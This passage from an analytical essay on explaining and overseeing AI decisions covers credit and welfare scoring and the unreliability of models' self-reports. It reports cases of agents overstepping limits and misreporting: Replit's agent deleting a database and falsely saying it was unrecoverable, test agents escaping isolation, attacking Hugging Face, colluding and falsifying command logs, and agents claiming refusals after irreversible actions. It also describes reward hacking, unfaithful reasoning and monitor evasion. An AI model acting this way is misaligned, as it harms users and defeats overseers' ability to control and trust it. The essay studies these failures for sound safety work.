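The credit agency's misleading information illustrates a problem described in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to understand the system, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. A developer looking for a fault wants an accurate explanation, but a bank that expects a rejected applicant to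 challenge its decision has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying, because a complex model has no single true reason for an output. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same model and the same person, and the methods gave different answers about which inputs had mattered most. In a standard set of German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. The bank also chooses the model, and two models that gave the same answer in 94% of cases could still produce quite different explanations for a case on which they agreed.

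The choice of comparison group offers even more freedom, as an invented fraud score can show. The score adds one point for each year a recipient is under 70 and two points for each missed appointment. A 30-year-old who has missed four appointments scores 40 + 8 = 48. The city uses SHAP to explain her score, and for a simple sum like this one SHAP just compares her points for each input with the group's average:

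| Comparison group | Average age | Average missed appointments | Points due to age | Points due to missed appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 50 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| Recipients aged 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

With the first group, her age is the main reason for her score, while with the second, the only reason is her missed appointments. Both calculations are correct, but the second would give her no cause to suspect age discrimination.

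Like the proofs about attributions, this is a reason to test the model itself. Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation fits it, and that an examiner who can run it can look for discrimination directly.

The argument is strong against a company that decides for itself what to disclose. It applies less well to a city, which gains nothing from investigating honest people and has a duty to treat residents fairly. Rotterdam's willingness to share its code suggests that it was not a purely hostile institution. But it did not tell recipients about the model, and a department facing a complaint has reasons to defend what it did. The CJEU's ruling partly remedies this by letting a regulator or court see material that a company withholds from the individual. However, the regulator or court can check an explanation only if someone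 brings a case and it has enough staff.

### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by a decision need a justification, and that an explanation is the wrong thing to demand. They distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that makes the act right. Post-hoc explanations are meant to give the first kind but, in their view, usually fail to. A justification gives the second.

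A decision can have an explanation or a justification without having both. Supporters of validation point out that doctors can justify prescribing a drug even when scientists cannot explain how it works. Babic and colleagues imagine the opposite case, a simple, open formula for allocating donated organs that everyone could understand but nobody should accept, because it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car.

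Babic and colleagues compare a justification to an appeal. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not investigate what went on in the trial judge's mind. Similarly, justifying an AI system means asking whether its benefits and harms fall on people in a way that those responsible can defend morally. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to make that argument. They consider it particularly important when a decision concerns scarce resources or has severe consequences.

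Under this approach, Rotterdam would have had to justify investigating single mothers more often than other recipients. Their higher scores would not have been enough, because the model had learned from cases that officials chose. The city could have re-examined a random sample and compared how often it found fraud in each group. Even if the rates differed, it would have had to show that the gain justified the extra intrusion on the many women who had done nothing wrong. A perfect explanation of the model would not have shown whether the rates differed or whether the intrusion was justified.

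But an acceptable justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a city selects a man for investigation because of his nationality, then finds that he has also missed several appointments, an acceptable reason to investigate him. Under the appeal model, that reason might be enough. Babic and colleagues allow an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, and unlawful discrimination seems to warrant the same exception. They would also examine the pattern of outcomes, which could reveal discrimination against a group but not whether nationality decided this man's case. To find that out, someone would have to change his nationality in the data and run the model again.

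### How a duty to give reasons can discipline an institution

Even a flawed explanation may be worth requiring because of what an institution has to do to produce it. Babic and colleagues make this case for justifications, and much of it applies to explanations too. An official who must give reasons has to commit to a statement that others can examine, and writing it down may make her think before she decides. Giving a person reasons also shows them some respect, even if the decision does not change. Babic and colleagues warn that reasons can also be used to placate people, and they do not accept placating people as grounds for requiring reasons.

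In Rotterdam, a duty to explain each selection would have forced the welfare department to record when it had used the model, decide who was responsible for answering questions and find out what the inputs meant. The Court of Audit criticised the department for failures of this kind. With such a duty, the department might have discovered, before any recipient asked, that it could not defend some of the inputs.

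The Austrian case is the best evidence for this view. The company's account was wrong or at least badly incomplete, but because it had given one, the courts could compare it with the score that had led to the refusal. As Bordt and colleagues point out, a model's owner can choose a convenient explanation. But a regulator with access to the model can test that explanation, and an owner that expects such tests has a reason to be accurate.

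The right to an explanation is a weaker check if it depends on individuals to enforce it. Welfare recipients are among the people least likely to complain, and each sees only their own case. A single mother in Rotterdam could have received an accurate explanation of her score without learning that the model selected other single mothers unusually often. The journalists found that pattern because they had the model and the data, and could compare thousands of scores.

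## Language models' accounts of their own reasoning and actions

Rotterdam's welfare recipients would have needed an official or software to tell them what the city's model had done. A system built on a language model can write its own account, before it acts or when someone questions it afterwards. The account is in ordinary language, so users need no training to follow it, but it may not match what the system did. The account's accuracy matters most after something has gone wrong, when people have to decide quickly whether they can still undo the damage.

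### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. The agent is a language model that can run commands as well as write text. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reports. The project was under a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On the ninth day of the trial, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware.

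Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. In replies he published, the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". It also wrote that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduces. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025).

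| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database | True: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Nobody could restore the data | False: Lemkin restored it |
| It had "panicked" | Nothing to check the claim against |

The true statement added little to what Lemkin knew. His question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent could produce a convincing confession by agreeing with him. The model learned to write from human text, and a human programmer might say "panicked" after such a mistake, so the word need not correspond to anything in the computation that led to the deletion. It also didn't show Replit how to prevent another deletion. Masad's explanation was more useful. An agent working on software in development had been able to reach live data, and Replit responded by automatically separating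 development from live data.

The false statement was more dangerous than the unverifiable one because it concerned whether the harm was reversible. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on the data, and a temporary loss would have become permanent. The opposite mistake could be worse, because an agent that wrongly reports that a backup exists could persuade its user to approve an irreversible deletion.

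Lemkin could have checked the statement without the agent's help. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data, so he had other reasons to distrust its reports. Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, which don't explain what triggered the deletion.

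### Hints that change an answer

Lemkin was asking the agent about something it had already done. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might be more trustworthy than an explanation given afterward, because the answer can depend on it. Researchers have tested this by giving models a reason to change their answers and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

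*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known test, which researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or information the model was not supposed to have. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

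When a hint had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and detailed account is not necessarily complete. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

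Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and suggestions from the user (53.9%).

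Some newer models do much better than those in Anthropic's test, but even the best failed to mention the hint about one time in ten. The figures also depend on how researchers classify acknowledgements. In an earlier study, Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For user suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

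A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword search may also count passages that mention a hint without admitting its influence. Whatever the cause, a company that shows users only the final answer withholds the more informative text.

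How often a model reports a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints in its reasoning but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A high reporting rate for one kind of influence is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, including kinds a developer has not tested.

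Tests with planted hints also cannot measure how often reasoning omits other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) investigates this with ordinary questions, partly by looking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives a different plausible argument for each answer, at least one of those arguments cannot be what determined its answer. In this study, models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

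Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the written steps probably did not determine it. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. For some problems, a model can instead translate the question into a computer program whose output is the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produce it. But few decisions about a patient or a live database translate into a program so easily.

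As with feature attributions, a hint that appears in the reasoning gives a developer a useful lead, but its absence does not rule out that a hint influenced the model.

Supporters of reading models' reasoning reasonably reply that a safety monitor doesn't need a complete account, only one that usually contains signs of trouble. Young attributes a version of this argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that mirrors the computation exactly from reasoning that correlates with dangerous behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, which is a reason to expect such a correlation. A model can copy an answer from a hint without these steps, but it needs them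 to carry out a long attack on a computer network.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet. The agents got out. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released. OpenAI published a technical report the following month, and its dates show how each sign of trouble reached the company:

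| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What alerted OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed disallowed access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool; staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | The outage; OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
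| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July, after the second security alert, when it found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken.

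The agents had been writing out their reasoning the whole time. OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' reasoning, but mainly when staff used them to write code, and less in research runs like these. A security tool stopped the agents eight days after the break-in began, by flagging unusual activity. Their reasoning became useful afterwards, when investigators wanted to know why the break-in had happened.

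OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model. The training process had rewarded some agents for getting around the rules of a task. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, copied the hidden original and was rewarded. OpenAI also learned from the records why the tests went wrong. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198.

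OpenAI also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have, and about 700 joined the attack. According to their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. This rules out the explanation that they had misunderstood what OpenAI allowed.

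The two investigations both relied on the agents' reasoning but disagree about motive. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Stated reasoning is therefore evidence that investigators have to interpret, like letters or diaries, and they can disagree about what it shows.

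### When the records of actions were less reliable than the reasoning

Ignoring what agents write and looking only at what they do would have been risky at Hugging Face, because some agents learned to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the records, about 7%, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they cannot exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding, unless those logs differ from the records that OpenAI gave to the outside researchers.

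The agents made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, and even those planning to deceive the scorer wrote openly about it. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but part of the reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning. A model punished for writing about cheating might learn to stop writing about it without learning to stop cheating.

If developers use a model's reasoning as a safety test, they will be under pressure to produce models whose reasoning looks safe, and may do so without intending to. Replit's agent gave its account in reply to an angry customer, and developers have good reason to train models to sound apologetic in that situation.

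There is also far too much reasoning for people to read. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the records. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary omitted that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but admit that they might not have noticed.

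### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and testing. It claims that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the July break-in. That may well be true, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made the claim, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the agreed starting date at 26 June, though nearly all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their review.

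An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious activity to the test and learned that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages, yet they let the test continue. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have shown staff how serious this was, or it might have produced one more alert for them to explain away. To remove that choice, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

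Whether people keep to such a rule depends on how many alerts are false, which OpenAI has not said. Suppose a company runs a million agents a month, ten of which are heading for a serious break-in. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless agents would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, a much lower share than for the sepsis alarm at Tufts. Staff who paused their work for every alarm would soon want a higher threshold, which would let more of the ten through.

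The openness of the agents at Hugging Face may not last either. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A researcher commenting on Nanda's essay thinks the most dangerous future models may reason in a form that people cannot read at all. A developer who relies on readable reasoning in a safety case would need to retest the claim for every new model.

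### Looking inside the model

When a model's account of its reasoning may be misleading, investigators can examine its computation instead. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine what it writes next. Researchers can train a probe, a small and simple model, to detect a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when the text is deceptive. They can also steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations, then watch how its behaviour changes. More ambitiously, they can use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many separate patterns, then try to work out what each one represents.

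These methods have an advantage over asking the model because they don't require it to admit anything. Anthropic tested what they could add in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for anything worrying in the model. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

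The result supports the earlier argument that a regulator should examine a system directly instead of accepting the provider's explanation. It is weaker evidence for inspecting activations in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data, where the researchers had put traces of the objective. With so few teams, chance or skill may explain part of the difference. The researchers also knew that there was something to find. A developer examining an ordinary model before release does not know that, and a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor.

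Steering can help researchers test models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so researchers can try to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse. Nanda's December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on this problem in its Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. His team at Google DeepMind has therefore given up trying to understand models completely and now looks for methods that measurably help with specific safety problems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he called probes a "really boring technique" that works.

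The plan OpenAI published in August in response to the break-in relies on isolation, monitoring of reasoning and actions, and changes to training and testing. It does not mention inspecting activations.

### The hope for a reliable test

Supporters of this research hope it will eventually provide more than useful clues. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that companies cannot fully limit the behaviour of systems they do not understand, which keeps those systems out of financial and safety-critical work where a few mistakes could do great harm. Developers now find ways around a model's safeguards only by chance. If they could look inside the model, he suggested, they might systematically block all of them.

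A capable and deceptive system could write whatever its examiners wanted to read, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda acknowledges that this argument is intuitively appealing, and he once accepted it. He now thinks it compares the known faults of testing behaviour with an idealised version of looking inside a model, when looking inside also has serious faults. Models seem to represent many concepts in overlapping patterns, so one set of numbers can have several meanings. The tools that separate these patterns also lose some of the information.

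The discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* centers on the difficulty of showing that a model has no mechanism for deception. Investigators who don't find one have to show that they didn't simply miss it. One participant suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain.

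Nanda concludes that, without a major breakthrough, neither reading activations nor testing behaviour will provide highly reliable protection against systems far more capable than people. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even that would not be enough if the danger arose many times, as the invented example of the company's records illustrates.

He still wants developers to use these methods as one layer of a "defence-in-depth strategy". Extra layers help only if they don't tend to fail together. A model's words and activations come from the same computation, so checks on them are likely to share some failures, but a model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning may not have learned to change its activations.

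Nanda also suggests that developers could put the same question to many copies of a model and look for inconsistencies, as police do when they interview suspects separately. Lemkin could have done something similar by asking a copy of Replit's agent that hadn't seen his accusation whether a rollback was possible. The method works only if the copies cannot coordinate their answers, but OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate when OpenAI believed it had isolated them.

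Nanda is less pessimistic about systems that are powerful but not far beyond human ability, and he doubts his own forecasts because AI systems may soon do much of the research. His argument would be easier to assess if developers regularly published how often their probes miss known cases. Some researchers prefer not to depend on the outcome. In the discussion of his essay, one explains that AI control research usually assumes that neither a model's answers nor its reasoning can be trusted, and relies mostly on establishing what the model can't do.

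## Limits set before the action

An agent can delete a database only if its account has permission to. Researchers who trust neither a model's answers nor its reasoning want developers to set limits like this, so that a wrong decision cannot take effect. One reason is that a hospital measures a model's accuracy before using it, and an engineer usually studies an explanation after the output exists, so neither step stops a particular wrong decision. The sepsis alarm's accuracy did not help the patients it missed, and Exponent traced the faulty Cruise manoeuvre only after the car had dragged someone. A pre-action check is a rule that runs before an action and can block it or send it to a person.

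A check made before the system acts can work even if nobody understands the model and the model is often wrong. Someone still has to decide which actions to limit and when the system should ask for help. Mathematicians have studied a simplified form of the second question.

### Learning when a mistake is final

Most learning algorithms improve by trying actions and seeing which ones work. The usual guarantee is that their average loss per step shrinks towards zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that a learner can recover from every mistake.

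In the model, an agent faces a series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, if none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

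The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 98% chance of getting through all the steps and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 3 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks a question approaches zero too.

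The agent needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Their first theorem shows that, even under this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks questions on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

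A version of their construction with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions has no risk. The other has a risk that is zero at the section's edges and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose in another. The agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 decisions and is wrong in about 450,000. The average risk of a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

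An agent that asked one question in every section would be safe here. But it doesn't know how narrow the sections are, and the proof always makes them so narrow that there are more sections than questions.

### When the mentor's behaviour is learnable

The second theorem gives a more hopeful result for cases where the mentor's policy belongs to a set of policies that the agent knows and can learn to choose from. For example, the agent may know that a doctor treats every patient whose temperature is above some cut-off, but not know the cut-off. Each answer from the doctor narrows the range of possible cut-offs.

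Even this simple set can defeat a learner if an opponent picks the patients, because the opponent can keep choosing temperatures in the range where the learner is still unsure. Plaut and colleagues therefore require one of two conditions. Either the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means a good learner makes a limited number of mistakes whoever picks the cases, or it has a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, and the cases don't cluster too tightly.

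A fairly natural algorithm works under either condition. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. On the remaining steps, it picks a policy according to the weights, but follows it only if the situation resembles one in which the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be.

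Both the regret and the share of steps with a question then tend to zero. For situations described by a single number, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the proved rates work out like this:

| Decisions | Questions to the mentor | Wrong actions | Added risk of each | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 (10%) | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion (1%) | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |

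Over a longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but each is so close to something the mentor has approved that the total risk falls. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a dangerous mentor will be dangerous too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

### Environments that cannot be reset

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), considers agents that must earn a reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments that their actions can change permanently.

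A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some earlier theories avoided the problem by comparing the agent with the best it could do from wherever it had ended up. An agent in Hell succeeds by that standard, because all its options there are equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. In a run of 1,000 steps, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is 999, one for every step after the first.

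The proof starts with an algorithm that works when mistakes don't matter and adapts it to learn only from the questions it asks. It then adds the check for unfamiliar situations, which keeps the agent almost as safe as its mentor. The last step shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly the mentor's reward. The average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both tend to zero. The agent is never reset and may never see the same situation twice.

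Both results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. Local generalization must hold, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable. The agent must also measure how similar two situations are, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The Cruise car had this kind of problem when it registered a side impact. It had a rule for side impacts, so nothing prompted it to ask for help.

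Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, perfect detection of unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly when a situation has many features. At the rates in the 2025 paper, again leaving out constants, an agent with ten features and a million decisions would ask about half the time. That share would fall to 10% only after about 10²² decisions.

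In both models, the mentor also answers immediately, so the agent never loses its chance to act by asking a question. A surgeon whose supervisor is down the corridor or asleep may have to act before getting an answer.

These limits still leave a reason to prefer a system that copies a safe person and asks when unsure over one that experiments. In the pneumonia case, a learner that copied the doctors would have kept admitting patients with asthma, whereas the model that learned from outcomes rated them as low-risk. But a system that copies people loses most of the chance to do better than they do.

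### One score or a list of conditions

A company that wants to install a check this year needs a rule it can write down, and two proposals from 2026 disagree on how that rule should combine information about an action. Kalafaoglu combines a decision's probability, impact, irreversibility and uncertainty in a single risk function and sets a threshold that the decision must satisfy before anyone carries it out. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a protocol called Right-to-Act, under which an action goes ahead only if every required condition holds.

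Suppose an agent proposes to wipe an old customer database. It scores 1 for authorisation, 0 for reversibility because nobody could recover the data, and 1 for confidence that the data is out of date. The average is 0.67, so the agent wipes the database if the threshold is 0.6. A rule that requires every condition to be met would prevent this, however confident the agent is, because the deletion can't be reversed.

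Lavi proves that a weighted score can let a failed condition through in this way, and concludes that no choice of weights can prevent it, though a higher threshold sometimes can. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the average behave exactly like the list, since losing any one condition would lower the score to 0.67. Lavi would reply, correctly, that such a score has become a list of hard conditions. The two designs differ more clearly when the values can lie between 0 and 1. If the data were partly recoverable, at 0.4, the average would be 0.8 and the agent would clear the higher threshold as well.

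A list of conditions that must all be met can block many sound actions. If a check has ten conditions and each wrongly fails a sound action 5% of the time, independently of the others, the list would block about 40% of sound actions. A score that allowed one failure would block only about 9%, but it would also allow an action that failed a single critical condition. A designer could reasonably make two or three conditions absolute, such as authority and recoverability, and score the rest.

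When Lavi's protocol blocks an action, it can defer the action, pass it to a person or ask for more information, and it doesn't count the block as an error. In his example, software is about to disable a user's account because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, high confidence and earlier suspicious activity. Nobody has checked the context, and the flags could come from a hacked device or a group of people filing false reports together. The score is high enough to disable the account, but the protocol's checklist requires more information first.

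Neither proposal has evidence from the field. Lavi's case is hypothetical, and he leaves the choice of conditions to each industry. In the abstract, Kalafaoglu claims a scalable and robust foundation but mentions no trial in a working organisation. It is still unknown how many harmful actions either design would stop, or how many useful ones it would block.

### Harm that the output does not show

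An action can meet the condition "authorised" only if someone has recorded what the system may do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the safety of agents has to come from this record. A threatening or defamatory message is harmful because of what it contains, so a developer can use examples of such messages to train a model not to write them. A command to delete user 7731 contains nothing harmful, so whether it does harm depends on whether the user granted the authority to delete accounts and whether the instruction came from the user at all.

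In one attack, an agent retrieves a document containing a request to demonstrate the account-deletion feature on a particular user, supposedly as part of a quality test. A model without special training refused. A model trained to reject hidden instructions carried out the deletion because the request contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger. It did so in 78% of such attacks. The same kind of training made models fail at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for models without it.

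Agents also use more authority than they need when no attacker is involved. In one of the studies that Li and Zhao discuss, models used only the authority the task needed in fewer than 15% of requests. A tool that covers a single folder requires the folder's name, while a tool that covers the whole account requires little or no input, so the broad tool is easier to call. The user sees that the task is finished but not that the agent used more access than it needed.

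Li and Zhao want an outside program to compare each proposed action with the authority the user granted, and permit it, narrow it or send it to a person. This applies least privilege, a security engineering principle much older than language models.

Li and Zhao overstate one step of their argument when they say that the granted authority is absent from the text the model reads, since a user can write it there. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent not to touch anything, and it deleted his database anyway. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A model can therefore have the information and still go ahead, which is a better reason for outside enforcement than the one they give. Their position paper also interprets other studies, so it supports the diagnosis more than the remedy.

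Other tests suggest that agents are poor judges of when to stop. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one should look for the seat before it cancels. *AgentAbstain* (2026), the benchmark that uses this example, found agents that took irreversible actions first and then claimed to have refused, which it calls post-hoc abstention. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some requests to cancel a record matched two records. In one version of the test, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an agent that proceeds silently leaves no record of what it didn't know and gives no one a chance to step in.

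### Grading autonomy by what people can undo

Few organisations would accept having a person approve every click, so designers usually want closer control of actions that are harder to undo. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise software agents, the developer labels each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), never irreversible (scrolling a page) or possibly irreversible (clicking a button). The system asks the user before taking actions of the first type and takes those of the second without asking. For the third, a separate language model determines whether to ask the user.

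*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, which a developer can always roll back by deleting part of its working text, from its changes to the world, which may be permanent. It counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It works out the steps that would undo an action and shows them to the user before approval. The user can then judge a specific plan, such as "restore from last night's copy, losing 11 hours of orders", and can treat a blank one as a warning.

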